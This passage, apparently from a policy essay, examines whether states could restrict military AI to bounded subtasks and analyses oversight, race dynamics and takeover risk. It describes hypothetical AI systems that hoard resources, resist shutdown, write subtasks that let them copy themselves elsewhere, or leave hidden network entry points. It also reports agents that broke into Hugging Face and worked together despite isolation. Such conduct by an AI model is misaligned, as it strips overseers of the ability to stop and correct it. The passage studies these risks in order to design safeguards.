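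Researchers could test the question more directly with a months-long simulation of a ministry. One group of agents would be ordered to secure lasting advantage over a rival, a second would get an equally demanding order that involved no rival, and a third would get a list of limited tasks. Halfway through, the official who gave the orders would plainly cancel them and announce a treaty. The researchers would then check whether the agents had accumulated computing power or permissions beyond what they were given, whether they gave these up, and whether the first group behaved worse than the second. If the agents with the national mandate gave everything back as readily as the others, premise 4 would look much weaker for systems of that kind. If they had hidden a reserve and kept it, the role-play explanation would have to account for months of consistent concealment.

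## The reply that human command sets bounded subtasks

In most of the calculations so far, state A gives its system the whole mandate. A defence ministry could object that it would never do this. A general tells a captain to hold a crossroads until noon, and keeps the larger aim of securing lasting advantage over the enemy for himself and his staff. If A's commanders treat AI systems the same way, no system ever receives an open-ended mandate, and premise 5 is false.

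### The test for a bounded subtask

An assignment is a bounded subtask only if it meets five requirements:

- an end state that someone can check, such as a report on each of 200 networks;
- a deadline, after which the assignment is over whether or not the system has succeeded;
- a scope, which lists what the system may act on and excludes everything else;
- a resource limit on computing power, money and access, including any work the system gets other machines or people to do;
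- no credit for exceeding the end state, or for anything that happens after the deadline.

Giving a system no extra credit for exceeding its task limits what it can gain by misbehaving. Suppose a system has a 97% chance of checking all 200 networks by 30 June with the 500 chips its operators have given it. Taking more chips could raise that chance by at most three percentage points, so an aversion of 0.04 to breaking its limits would outweigh any possible gain. In one of the earlier stop-order examples, the system with the national mandate needed an aversion of at least 0.44.

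The subtask should also be achievable. If the system had only a 30% chance of finishing in time, breaking its limits could raise that chance by up to 70 percentage points. A definite end is not enough to keep a system within its limits, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on a narrow task that had one.

Suppose ministers order the system to stop on 10 June, before it finishes its subtask, and unfinished work earns no credit. The system gets nothing if it obeys or if it resists and fails, so unless it is averse to resisting, it should resist however poor its chances. By contrast, the system with the national mandate had a reason to obey when its chances were poor, because a failed struggle would have hurt A.

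The remedy is to count the task as complete either when the system has reported on all 200 networks or when it stops on the joint staff's command. As in the earlier examples, the credit for stopping would still have to match the system's prospects of finishing, but designers can forecast a month of network checks much better than the future of a country.

### The mandate rewritten as five subtasks

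A ministry that wanted lasting advantage over B might begin with these assignments:

1. By 30 June, check the 200 listed government networks in A for flaws and report each flaw to the network's owner.
2. By 15 March, forecast B's chip output for next year from 40 listed sources.
3. By 1 September, submit three designs that would cut the cost of cooling A's data centres by at least 10%, tested only in simulation.
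4. By 10 May, draft four possible offers for trade talks with ally C.
5. By 1 October, prepare a way to disable one named radar station in B for six hours, and give it to the joint staff without using it.

Each system gets its own chips and accounts, receives no extra reward for exceeding the standard, and has completed its task if the joint staff orders it to stop.

| Subtask | Reason to gather resources | Reason to weaken rivals | Reason to resist shutdown |
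|---|---|---|---|
| Network check | At most 3 points of extra success | None | None after 30 June |
| Chip forecast | Small, because the sources are fixed | None if analysts grade the report on arrival | None after 15 March |
| Cooling designs | Larger if a 10% saving is hard to find | None | None after 1 September |
| Trade offers | Small | None, but some reason to mislead the minister if his approval is the score | None after 10 May |
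| Radar plan | Access to B's networks would help | Limited to preparing against one station | None after 1 October, unless the plan needs upkeep |

In the chip forecast, the system's credit could easily depend on events after the deadline. If analysts grade the report in March by its use of the sources, B's later output doesn't affect the grade. If they instead wait a year and compare the forecast with B's actual output, the system has a reason to influence that output until then. A system that had forecast 10 million chips, and saw B heading for 12 million, could improve its grade by sabotaging one of B's factories.

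The radar plan could also leave an ongoing task, because it may depend on software hidden in B's network that has to keep working until someone uses it. The ministry would have to assign each month's upkeep separately or let the plan go out of date.

Completing all five subtasks does not secure lasting advantage. On 2 October the ministers have to decide what to ask for next, so they still hold the open-ended aim.

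All this assumes that each system's goal is to complete its assignment. A system that valued national advantage for its own sake might do the same work for other reasons, and it could also use a list of flaws in 200 of A's networks to break into them. The written limits would then restrain it only as far as something outside the system enforced them.

### Assignments that only look bounded

Short, practical orders can fail the test as badly as grand ones.

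| Requirement | "Map this port by Friday" | "Keep the strait open" | "Maintain superiority in cyberspace" |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state | A map, at no stated level of detail | None | None |
| Deadline | Friday | None | None |
| Scope | The port | Unclear, since threats come from outside the strait | Any network |
| Resource limit | None | None | None |
| No extra credit | Not stated | Fails, since every further day counts | Fails, since a larger lead is safer |

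The port order needs only small changes. As written, a system could spend the time until Friday making the map ever more detailed, perhaps by breaking into the harbour office for its charts. The drafter could ask for one depth reading every five metres across the port's four square kilometres (160,000 in total), limit the system to two named boats, and bar it from the harbour's computers.

"Keep the strait open" is a standing task. If mines have a 1 in 200 chance of closing the strait on any given day, the chance of a year without a closure is about 16%. Raising that chance to 95% requires cutting the daily risk to about 1 in 7,000. A system with that aim would have reason to target minelayers in harbour, mines in warehouses and eventually the factory that makes them.

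The navy could instead order the system to escort 12 listed ships through the strait between 3 and 9 May, using four patrol boats and firing only on craft that attack. The navy would still want the strait open in June, but an officer, rather than the system, would be responsible for that aim from week to week. If B asked for talks on 8 May, she could decide not to issue another order.

"Maintain superiority in cyberspace" is also a standing task, and it is less limited than keeping the strait open because superiority, like advantage, is relative. A system could keep the strait open without weakening B if B left the ships alone. The cyberspace order restricts the national mandate to computers, but computers now control much of everything else.

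### How officers write orders

The reply's strongest practical support is that armed forces already divide large aims into limited assignments. A standard US Army operation order has five paragraphs, covering the situation, the mission, execution, supply and support, and command and communications. The mission paragraph states who is to do what, when, where and why. For example, a company might have to seize a bridge by 06:00 so that the battalion can cross. The rest of the order can set boundaries, name a line the company must not pass and forbid artillery fire on a village.

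Orders and rules of engagement also reserve some decisions for particular people. A captain who sees an enemy headquarters beyond his unit's boundary may have to ask a named commander before attacking it, however good the opportunity. A ministry could apply the same rule to an AI system. The system could propose using more chips or entering another network, but it would have to wait for a named official to agree.

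The stated purpose of an order gives the reply less support. Armies state the purpose so that subordinates can adapt. If the enemy has blown up a bridge, a good captain looks for another crossing without waiting for new instructions. An AI system told to check networks "so that A stays ahead of B" could use the same latitude to do far more than check networks. The ministry could let the system use the purpose to interpret its task but not to add to it. A system that found the bridge destroyed would then report this and wait, which delays the work.

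The captain also knows a great deal that the order leaves out, including the law, his army's customs and what would get him court-martialled. The format works partly because its readers have this knowledge, so a ministry that uses it to instruct an AI system would have to check how the system interprets the orders.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012. The current public version, from January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.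 The directive also requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts acting in unintended ways, according to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in AGORA, a database of AI policies.

One of the directive's less famous provisions comes close to the idea of a bounded subtask. A weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or request further instructions. But this applies to single engagements, and the directive exempts cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons. It would probably not cover a system that planned A's rivalry with B from an office. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

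The directive is also due to change. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities". A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In the week the deadline expired, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* was still urging the Pentagon to use the update to build in human control. No new version appears to have become public since.

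The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting the human-judgement requirement into law and explaining what it involves. Under its draft, operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails. The system must also keep records of how it selected targets. But Congress had not agreed on the defence bill containing these provisions by 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

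The committee's draft would also forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Existing commitments on nuclear weapons are mostly statements of policy. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. The following month, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

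More specific American guidance from October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Trump's memorandum rescinds the 2024 memorandum that this guidance accompanied, along with its "associated guidance". The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, although it provides for a classified annex. The Senate draft would restore only part of this protection, since it covers the decision to launch but not the choice of targets. A president could personally decide whether to launch and still rely on an AI system to assess what the enemy was doing.

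These rules also don't require bounded subtasks. An officer could use her judgement once, to approve an order to keep the strait open, and the system could act on it for months. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report from Bloomberg. A Pentagon official replied that commanders remain in charge of every decision. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department holds the human operator and the chain of command responsible, not the software. Assigning responsibility does little to prevent a bad outcome unless the responsible people can see what the system is doing and stop it.

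### Why a government would want obedience

Even without rules, a government would have good reason to keep its systems under control. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists about how a national project might work. They strongly favour American advantage, but write that an AI-powered capability against rivals is "useless if it behaves unpredictably" and carries out its instructions with serious unwanted side effects. They also call for mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked.

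State A's interests favour safety more than the argument about its mandate suggests. A ministry has little use for a missile that sometimes chooses its own target, so it has more reason to demand reliability than a company selling a chatbot that sometimes makes things up. Trump's memorandum requires national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and steerability as the ability to shape its internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives.

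The definition of steerability does not limit those objectives, so a system that engineers had successfully steered towards lasting advantage would meet it. The same memorandum promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" while safeguarding the chain of command. State A's leaders have nearly the same two aims. The reply works only if officials give their systems the aim of safeguarding the chain of command and keep the aim of lasting advantage for themselves.

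The government's interest in control is better evidence that it would try to set limits than that the limits would hold. Harris and Harris acknowledge that superintelligence may be impossible to control, and a weak system may obey only because it predicts that resistance would fail.

### Many services in place of one strategist

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that very advanced AI could consist of many specialized services rather than a single agent with long-term goals. AI-assisted research would keep producing new services. One might translate documents, another design chips and a third check the designs for faults. Together they could do whatever a general superintelligence could, but none would have a goal covering all the work.

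State A's five subtasks would fit this scheme well. One service could check the networks and another could write the forecast, and neither would need information about the other. Drexler also argued that competition gives leaders little reason to hand over strategic decisions. Strategy rarely requires an answer within seconds, so leaders can ask AI systems to propose and criticise plans and still make the choice themselves.

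Developers have followed Drexler's proposal only in part. They sell many services, but one general-purpose model often provides many of them under different instructions, and developers increasingly run such models as agents that choose their own steps. According to NDTV, the Pentagon says it is building an "interoperable network of AI agents" to support commanders. Weapons have stayed closer to Drexler's proposal. Most "AI-enabled" drones now in service have human pilots and use narrow AI, according to Steckler's *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026).

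The scheme relies partly on services checking each other, and this safeguard is weaker when they share a model. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of faults, only 1% of faults get past both. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they may both miss the full 10%. A ministry could recover some of this protection by using models from different developers, clearing each copy's memory after a job and giving every job its own accounts.

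### How hard it would be to seize power

Steckler, a former company commander, argues that even if the limits failed and a system tried to turn its subtask into something larger, it would still be far from overpowering the armed forces. His essay considers three ways it might try: taking over the military's weapons, building its own, or persuading or threatening leaders into ordering their forces to stand down.

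Steckler doubts that the American military would ever hand over enough control for the first. It has more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, and thousands of aircraft and tanks. People operate most of this equipment, guard it physically and keep it off the internet. He was once responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and he thinks a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Drones still need people to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

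Replacing all this would be slow. Steckler points out that some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s and that the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. He accepts that a system could overcome any single obstacle but thinks it very unlikely to overcome them all, especially as people would be growing more alert to the danger in the meantime.

This difficulty helps the reply by making mistakes less harmful. The limits on a system with 500 chips and access to 200 networks don't have to be perfect if the system would need an army to gain anything by breaking them. It also gives a system that weighs its chances a reason to obey.

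No one appears to have answered Steckler directly, but he quotes a scenario from the researcher Ajeya Cotra that avoids part of his objection. In it, a rogue swarm of agents first gains control of an AI company and its future models. Governments and militaries may by then depend fully on these systems, so the swarm would not have to capture an old-fashioned army's equipment. Recent plans suggest that the armed forces could change faster than Steckler expects. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that in September 2026 the defence secretary ordered officials to prepare a path to an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. The Army followed with plans to speed up fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028. These are still plans, and the Pentagon's record with horses and floppy disks is a reason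 to expect delays.

The obstacles to a takeover may also fail together from a common cause. Suppose a takeover requires five things to go wrong, and each has a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five go wrong is about 1 in 400. Now suppose there is a 25% chance of a war that pushes the state to automate quickly. Each of the five has a 90% chance of going wrong if the war happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that all five go wrong is about 1 in 7.

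*Takeover Not Required*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grants that it is not unreasonable to object that people could track AI systems and catch them in the act. It describes such quick objections as vague, but no vaguer than the quick accounts of the danger that prompt them. Steckler's case is more detailed, and it makes a military takeover by a system like today's look very unlikely.

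The reply is much weaker against the argument about state A, which does not depend on a takeover. A system could hide a reserve of chips or delay a treaty by a year without capturing any military equipment. Steckler warns that poorly controlled AI in military settings poses large-scale threats well short of a takeover, and thinks that many measures against those threats would also reduce the risk of a takeover.

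### What the reply needs

The reply succeeds if six conditions hold:

1. People divide the national aim into subtasks and choose each new one. An AI planner that did so would have the open-ended mandate itself.
2. Every assignment meets all five requirements of the test, which means breaking standing tasks into dated ones.
3. The system can probably finish within its limits, and stopping on command counts as finishing.
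4. The system has no aim beyond its assignment, and keeps no chips, passwords or copies of itself when the assignment ends.
5. Barriers outside the system enforce its limits and prevent systems on separate subtasks from combining.
6. Someone with the authority to stop the work checks it often enough to notice a problem, using records the system could not alter.

Barriers matter less if the system has no aim beyond its subtask, and if they hold, they reduce the harm a hidden aim can do. But it would be difficult to compensate for the risk of using an AI as the planner, because the people at the barriers would be enforcing limits that the AI had written.

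Several of the conditions would need new institutions. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of a system's permissions. Either the technical staff or the leadership could trigger an emergency pause. For urgent warnings, she suggests a channel modelled on CRITIC, an American system for reporting threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Even an hour would be too long if an AI system could do serious damage in a minute, so its permissions would have to be narrow enough to prevent such damage before a warning arrived.

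If all six conditions hold, premise 5 is false for state A, so the argument fails for A even if the other four premises are true. A's leaders could keep seeking lasting advantage without any machine pursuing it for them. They could still misuse the radar plan, and they could not be sure that B had kept its own systems to bounded subtasks.

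## Whether subtasks would stay bounded under rivalry

A's defence ministry could probably keep its AI systems to bounded subtasks when rivalry with B is low. But every limit slows the work, takes up staff or withholds useful information, and these drawbacks will matter most to the ministry when B is catching up.

### Who divides the aim

Suppose the ministry runs 500 systems, each with a properly bounded subtask, and the assignments are written by an AI planner told to secure lasting advantage over B. None of the 500 systems has much reason to hoard chips, but the planner does, and it can get them by writing subtasks. One system negotiates the lease of a data centre by 1 May, another tests the site's power supply by 8 May, and another copies the planner's files there by 15 May. Together these assignments make the planner harder to switch off, even though each one is bounded and the planner,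 which sets the limits, breaks none of them.

The obvious answer is to leave planning to human staff. How much this slows the ministry down depends on how often the plan has to change. Suppose officers need three days to revise a plan that an AI system could revise in ten minutes. If the plan has to change once a month, the ministry works from an outdated plan about a tenth of the time. If it has to change every two days, the officers never catch up.

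Most of a long rivalry resembles the monthly case, since chip factories and alliances take years to build. Defending networks is more like the other case. Officers could authorise a short list of responses in advance, such as disconnecting any of A's 200 listed networks for up to an hour, but the response to an attack that the list did not cover would have to wait for their approval. AI tools may also add to the time pressure. According to the National Research Council's *Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines* (2014), computers had made it so easy to assemble information that decision times could shrink, which made human planners' work harder.

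The loss in quality is harder to judge, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of human and AI staffs planning a rivalry over several years. The models in Payne's nuclear games misjudged their opponents often enough to suggest that an AI planner might not yet do better than a human one. In narrower work, AI can greatly reduce the number of staff needed. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American corps using the Maven targeting software needed only about 20 people to match a 2003 targeting cell of about 2,000. A ministry that had saved so many staff would probably look for similar savings in its planning office, even though strategy is a different task from choosing targets.

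One compromise is to let an AI system propose subtasks and have officers choose among them. "Draft six possible subtasks by Friday" is a bounded subtask if the officers grade the draft when it arrives. But a system with an aim of its own could generate 40 options and show only the six that extended its access. Officers could guard against this by writing some options before they saw the system's list, and by asking a model from another developer for more. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), an article by three American officers about AI in strategic decisions, opens with an imagined limited nuclear exchange that human leaders in America and China still authorise themselves.

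### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose 20 officers must clear 1,200 proposals an hour, which is one a minute each without a break. If 2% of the proposals exceed their limits, each officer sees a bad one about every 50 minutes. After a morning of sound proposals, most people would stop expecting the next one to be bad.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's advice. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which volunteers monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Volunteers without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that mattered. Those with an aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to flag, although the gauges were accurate and in plain view. The gap is large, but the volunteers were not trained pilots, so the figures are a poor guide to how many errors A's officers would miss.

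In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to military work, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. The people who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training should therefore help A's officers, though a short course might make them rely on AI too much.

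The best-known account from a recent war is disputed. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham of *+972 Magazine* cited Israeli intelligence officers who said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. They said they mainly checked that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a rule that required only human approval would have made little difference, because a person did approve each strike.

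*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a trap in which policymakers respond to worries about an automated decision by adding a person to it. The person helps only if she has the time, information and authority to decide differently. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, went further in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018). He warned that by the time a decision reaches the operator, it is probably too late.

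A ministry could make approval meaningful by sending its officers fewer proposals. If a proper review takes ten minutes, 20 officers can review 120 proposals an hour, a tenth of the total. Fixed rules could approve routine proposals and send the officers any that involve a new network, extra chips or a target abroad. The system under review should not do this sorting.

The officers could then audit a random 5% of the routine proposals the next day. If 100 of those proposals were improper, the audit would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one, but it would miss a single improper proposal 95% of the time. The ministry could also plant bad proposals to see how many the officers stopped. If they stopped only 12 out of 20, their approval would be a weak barrier. If too many proposals still needed review, the ministry would have to slow the system down or relax the rules.

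### The reward for loosening limits

B faces the same choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) analyses this choice with a simple model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

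Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much a team can gain by taking risks. When µ is small, a team can easily win by skimping on precautions, but when it is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race.

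In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team reduces its safety level s by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the reduction raises its expected payoff by εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra ε risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so every team chooses that level, or full safety if µ is at least en.

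With two fully hostile states and µ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. They would do better if both took full precautions, since each would still win half the time. The table gives the risk of disaster for this race and three others, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
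|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five states, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two states, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two states, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity and a larger µ make the race safer, while more teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Good intelligence about B could therefore tempt A to loosen its limits.

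If s stands for the strictness of the limits on subtasks, then in the model A and B both loosen them, though each would rather that neither did. But the model assumes a single finish, whereas a rivalry between states lasts for years and each can respond to the other. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. They think states could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, because such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But A would find it much harder to verify how long B's officers spent on each approval.

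Danzig reached a similar conclusion without a formal model in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. He argued that pursuing military superiority should be expected to increase the risk of losing control, because complex and opaque technologies produce accidents and unforeseen interactions. Deterrence discourages attacks but not accidents. New technologies also spread to countries that may have lower safety standards. He thought keeping people in the loop brought little benefit, and less over time.

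Danzig wrote that nobody could reliably estimate how large the risks were. He recommended designing systems so that the armed forces could recover from failures, and working with opponents on shared controls and reporting. For A, that would mean choosing subtasks whose worst result it could repair, as well as limiting them.

### What risk officials might accept

Officials could also loosen limits knowingly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times as high. If two states each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one lost control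 of its AI would be 19%. With five states, it would be 41%.

The prediction rests on an analogy with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", with no cited example of an official accepting such odds. A simple calculation shows how an official might accept them, and how heavily that depends on how bad falling behind seems. Suppose A has a 50% chance of staying ahead with strict limits and an 80% chance with loose ones. Its officials value staying ahead at 100, falling behind at 20 and losing control at zero. Strict limits are then worth 60 to them. Loose limits are worth 84 if they keep control, so they would accept up to about a 29% risk of losing it. If they valued falling behind at 80, they would accept only about 6%.

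The belief that the United States and China are in an all-out race may be too pessimistic. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and point out that Washington has allowed the sale of some advanced chips to China, which would be odd in such a race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) accepts that countries are competing over military AI but denies that the competition fits the traditional definition of an arms race. The belief could still do harm if it is false, because the perception of a race would lead countries to deploy unsafe AI, as CNAS (2019) warned.

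### Whether limits are a handicap

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that precautions only slow a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggested that developers might have to make their systems safe in some respects for them to work at all. If precautions prevented enough failures to make up for half the slowdown, a team's score would become c − s/2, which has the same effect as doubling µ. For two fully hostile states with µ = 1, the risk of disaster would then fall from 67% to 42% if all capabilities are public, and from 50% to zero if none are known. If precautions made up for the whole slowdown, no team would gain by dropping them.

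Whether limits help A in practice depends on how often systems without them fail and how much harm the failures do. Suppose a subtask takes five days with limits and four without, so 50 subtasks take 250 days with limits and 200 without. If one of the 50 goes wrong without limits and A needs 30 days to repair the damage, the unlimited system still finishes first. If the repairs take 60 days, it finishes second. A failure that exposed an operation to B might do A much more harm than that.

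Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes a broader case for limited systems. He argues that AI tools can be extremely capable without combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and that people can join such tools into larger systems while overseeing them. He also expects superintelligence to absorb power rather than grant it, so a state that won by removing the limits on its AI might not benefit from winning. His argument addresses what states should build but does not show how a limited system would perform against an unlimited one.

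Some limits probably do more for performance than others. Testing a system and restricting its scope prevent serious mistakes, so these limits may well help more than they hinder. Waiting for an officer to approve each step often only adds delay, and a hurried ministry would probably drop that limit first.

OpenAI shelved a model that strayed outside its authorised scope, which suggests that even a company under strong competitive pressure can decide that an unreliable system is not worth releasing. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic suggests that governments can also consider a system unreliable because of its limits.

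### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed. In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed him to bar contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon.

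Anthropic challenged both designations. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California struck down one in August, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the law did not require him to show malicious intent.

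In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse still expected the court to agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), so the designation apparently remained in force while the case continued.

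The evidence before the court is the part of the dispute most relevant to A. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. A commander in A might have the same fear about a system that stopped at the limit of its assigned scope during a battle.

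That does not show that a government would abandon its own limits. Anthropic wanted to rule out certain uses, while a bounded subtask is a limit commanders set for themselves and can change. A ministry could reject every restriction from its supplier and still give its systems deadlines and narrow scopes. The Pentagon also kept using Anthropic's government model after the designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, so the restrictions had evidently not made it useless.

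The case does suggest that procedures are vulnerable in wartime. The Pentagon skipped steps that the law requires before such an exclusion. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority treated this as harmless error. The majority cited urgency, since a war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. If a court will excuse officials who skip a legal requirement in an emergency, A's officers are unlikely to face much trouble for skipping an internal review.

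### A campaign that nobody ordered

Even if A observes every limit, bounded subtasks can add up to something that no one chose. Suppose A's intelligence service uses an AI system to map B's electricity grid. The energy department uses another to buy spare transformers for A, and the trade ministry uses another to draft export controls on transformer parts. The joint staff orders a plan to disable one of B's control centres. Each subtask has a sensible purpose and a deadline. Together they would make it hard for B to repair its grid if A attacked, and B's officers could reasonably conclude that an attack was coming.

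Small risks add up in the same way. If A issues 60 subtasks in a year and each has an independent 2% chance of provoking B into serious retaliation, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will. No officer accepted that combined risk, because each approved only a 2% risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly argues from disasters such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island that analysts have to study the whole system of people and machines, because responsibly designed parts are not enough.

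The joint staff could notice such a campaign if every agency had to enter its subtasks in one register. Budget officials might spot the purchases, and a legislative committee with access to secrets could ask what they were for. A court would probably learn of the campaign only if someone sued. Secrecy makes the campaign harder to notice, since armed forces deliberately keep most officers from knowing about each other's operations. Sixty subtasks also form 1,770 pairs, so someone has to look for the combinations that matter.

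Whoever noticed would also need the authority to stop the work. A government could give a senior officer the power to cancel any subtask and set a limit on the year's total risk. A limit of 10% would allow five subtasks at 2% each, and an agency that wanted a sixth would have to persuade the officer to cancel another. Agencies would have an incentive to understate their risks, so someone else should make the estimates. The government could also have all subtasks expire on the same day, so that the campaign would end unless officials renewed it.

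Renewal might become automatic, however. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a country losing control through many small, apparently sensible decisions, each saving some time or money, until it cannot switch its AI systems off without endangering itself. Suppose A's navy assigns ship escorts to an AI system one week at a time. After three years, the navy has no officers left who can plan an escort. Each assignment still ends on schedule, but the navy has to issue the next one or leave its ships unprotected.

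The government in this example has lost much of its practical ability to stop using the systems. Instrumental convergence does not explain this loss, because no system has resisted shutdown or pursued any goal beyond its week's work. The navy could preserve that ability by running the escorts without the system for one week every quarter, though it would run them less well that week.

### When a system exceeds a narrow assignment

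The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together even though they were supposed to be isolated, so A's systems might do the same even if A gives them separate subtasks. Rendall and colleagues cite this incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. If the agents knew the rules, clearer wording would not have been enough to stop them, and A would need barriers that its systems could not get around.

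No recorded case shows an agent gathering resources to use after its task ended, or working towards the larger aims of the people who set the task. A system that broke its limits to meet one deadline could do serious damage, perhaps enough to start a war. But its misconduct would not build towards lasting advantage unless something connected one assignment to the next.

Training could lead a model to connect assignments that its orders treat as separate. Suppose developers train a model on a year of monthly assignments and reward it for the year's total. If the model leaves a hidden entry point in a network in March, it can do April's work faster and earn a higher reward. It could therefore learn to prepare for future assignments even though no written order gives credit for anything after its deadline. Developers can reduce this risk by scoring each month separately and giving the next month's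 work to a copy that has none of the earlier copy's access.

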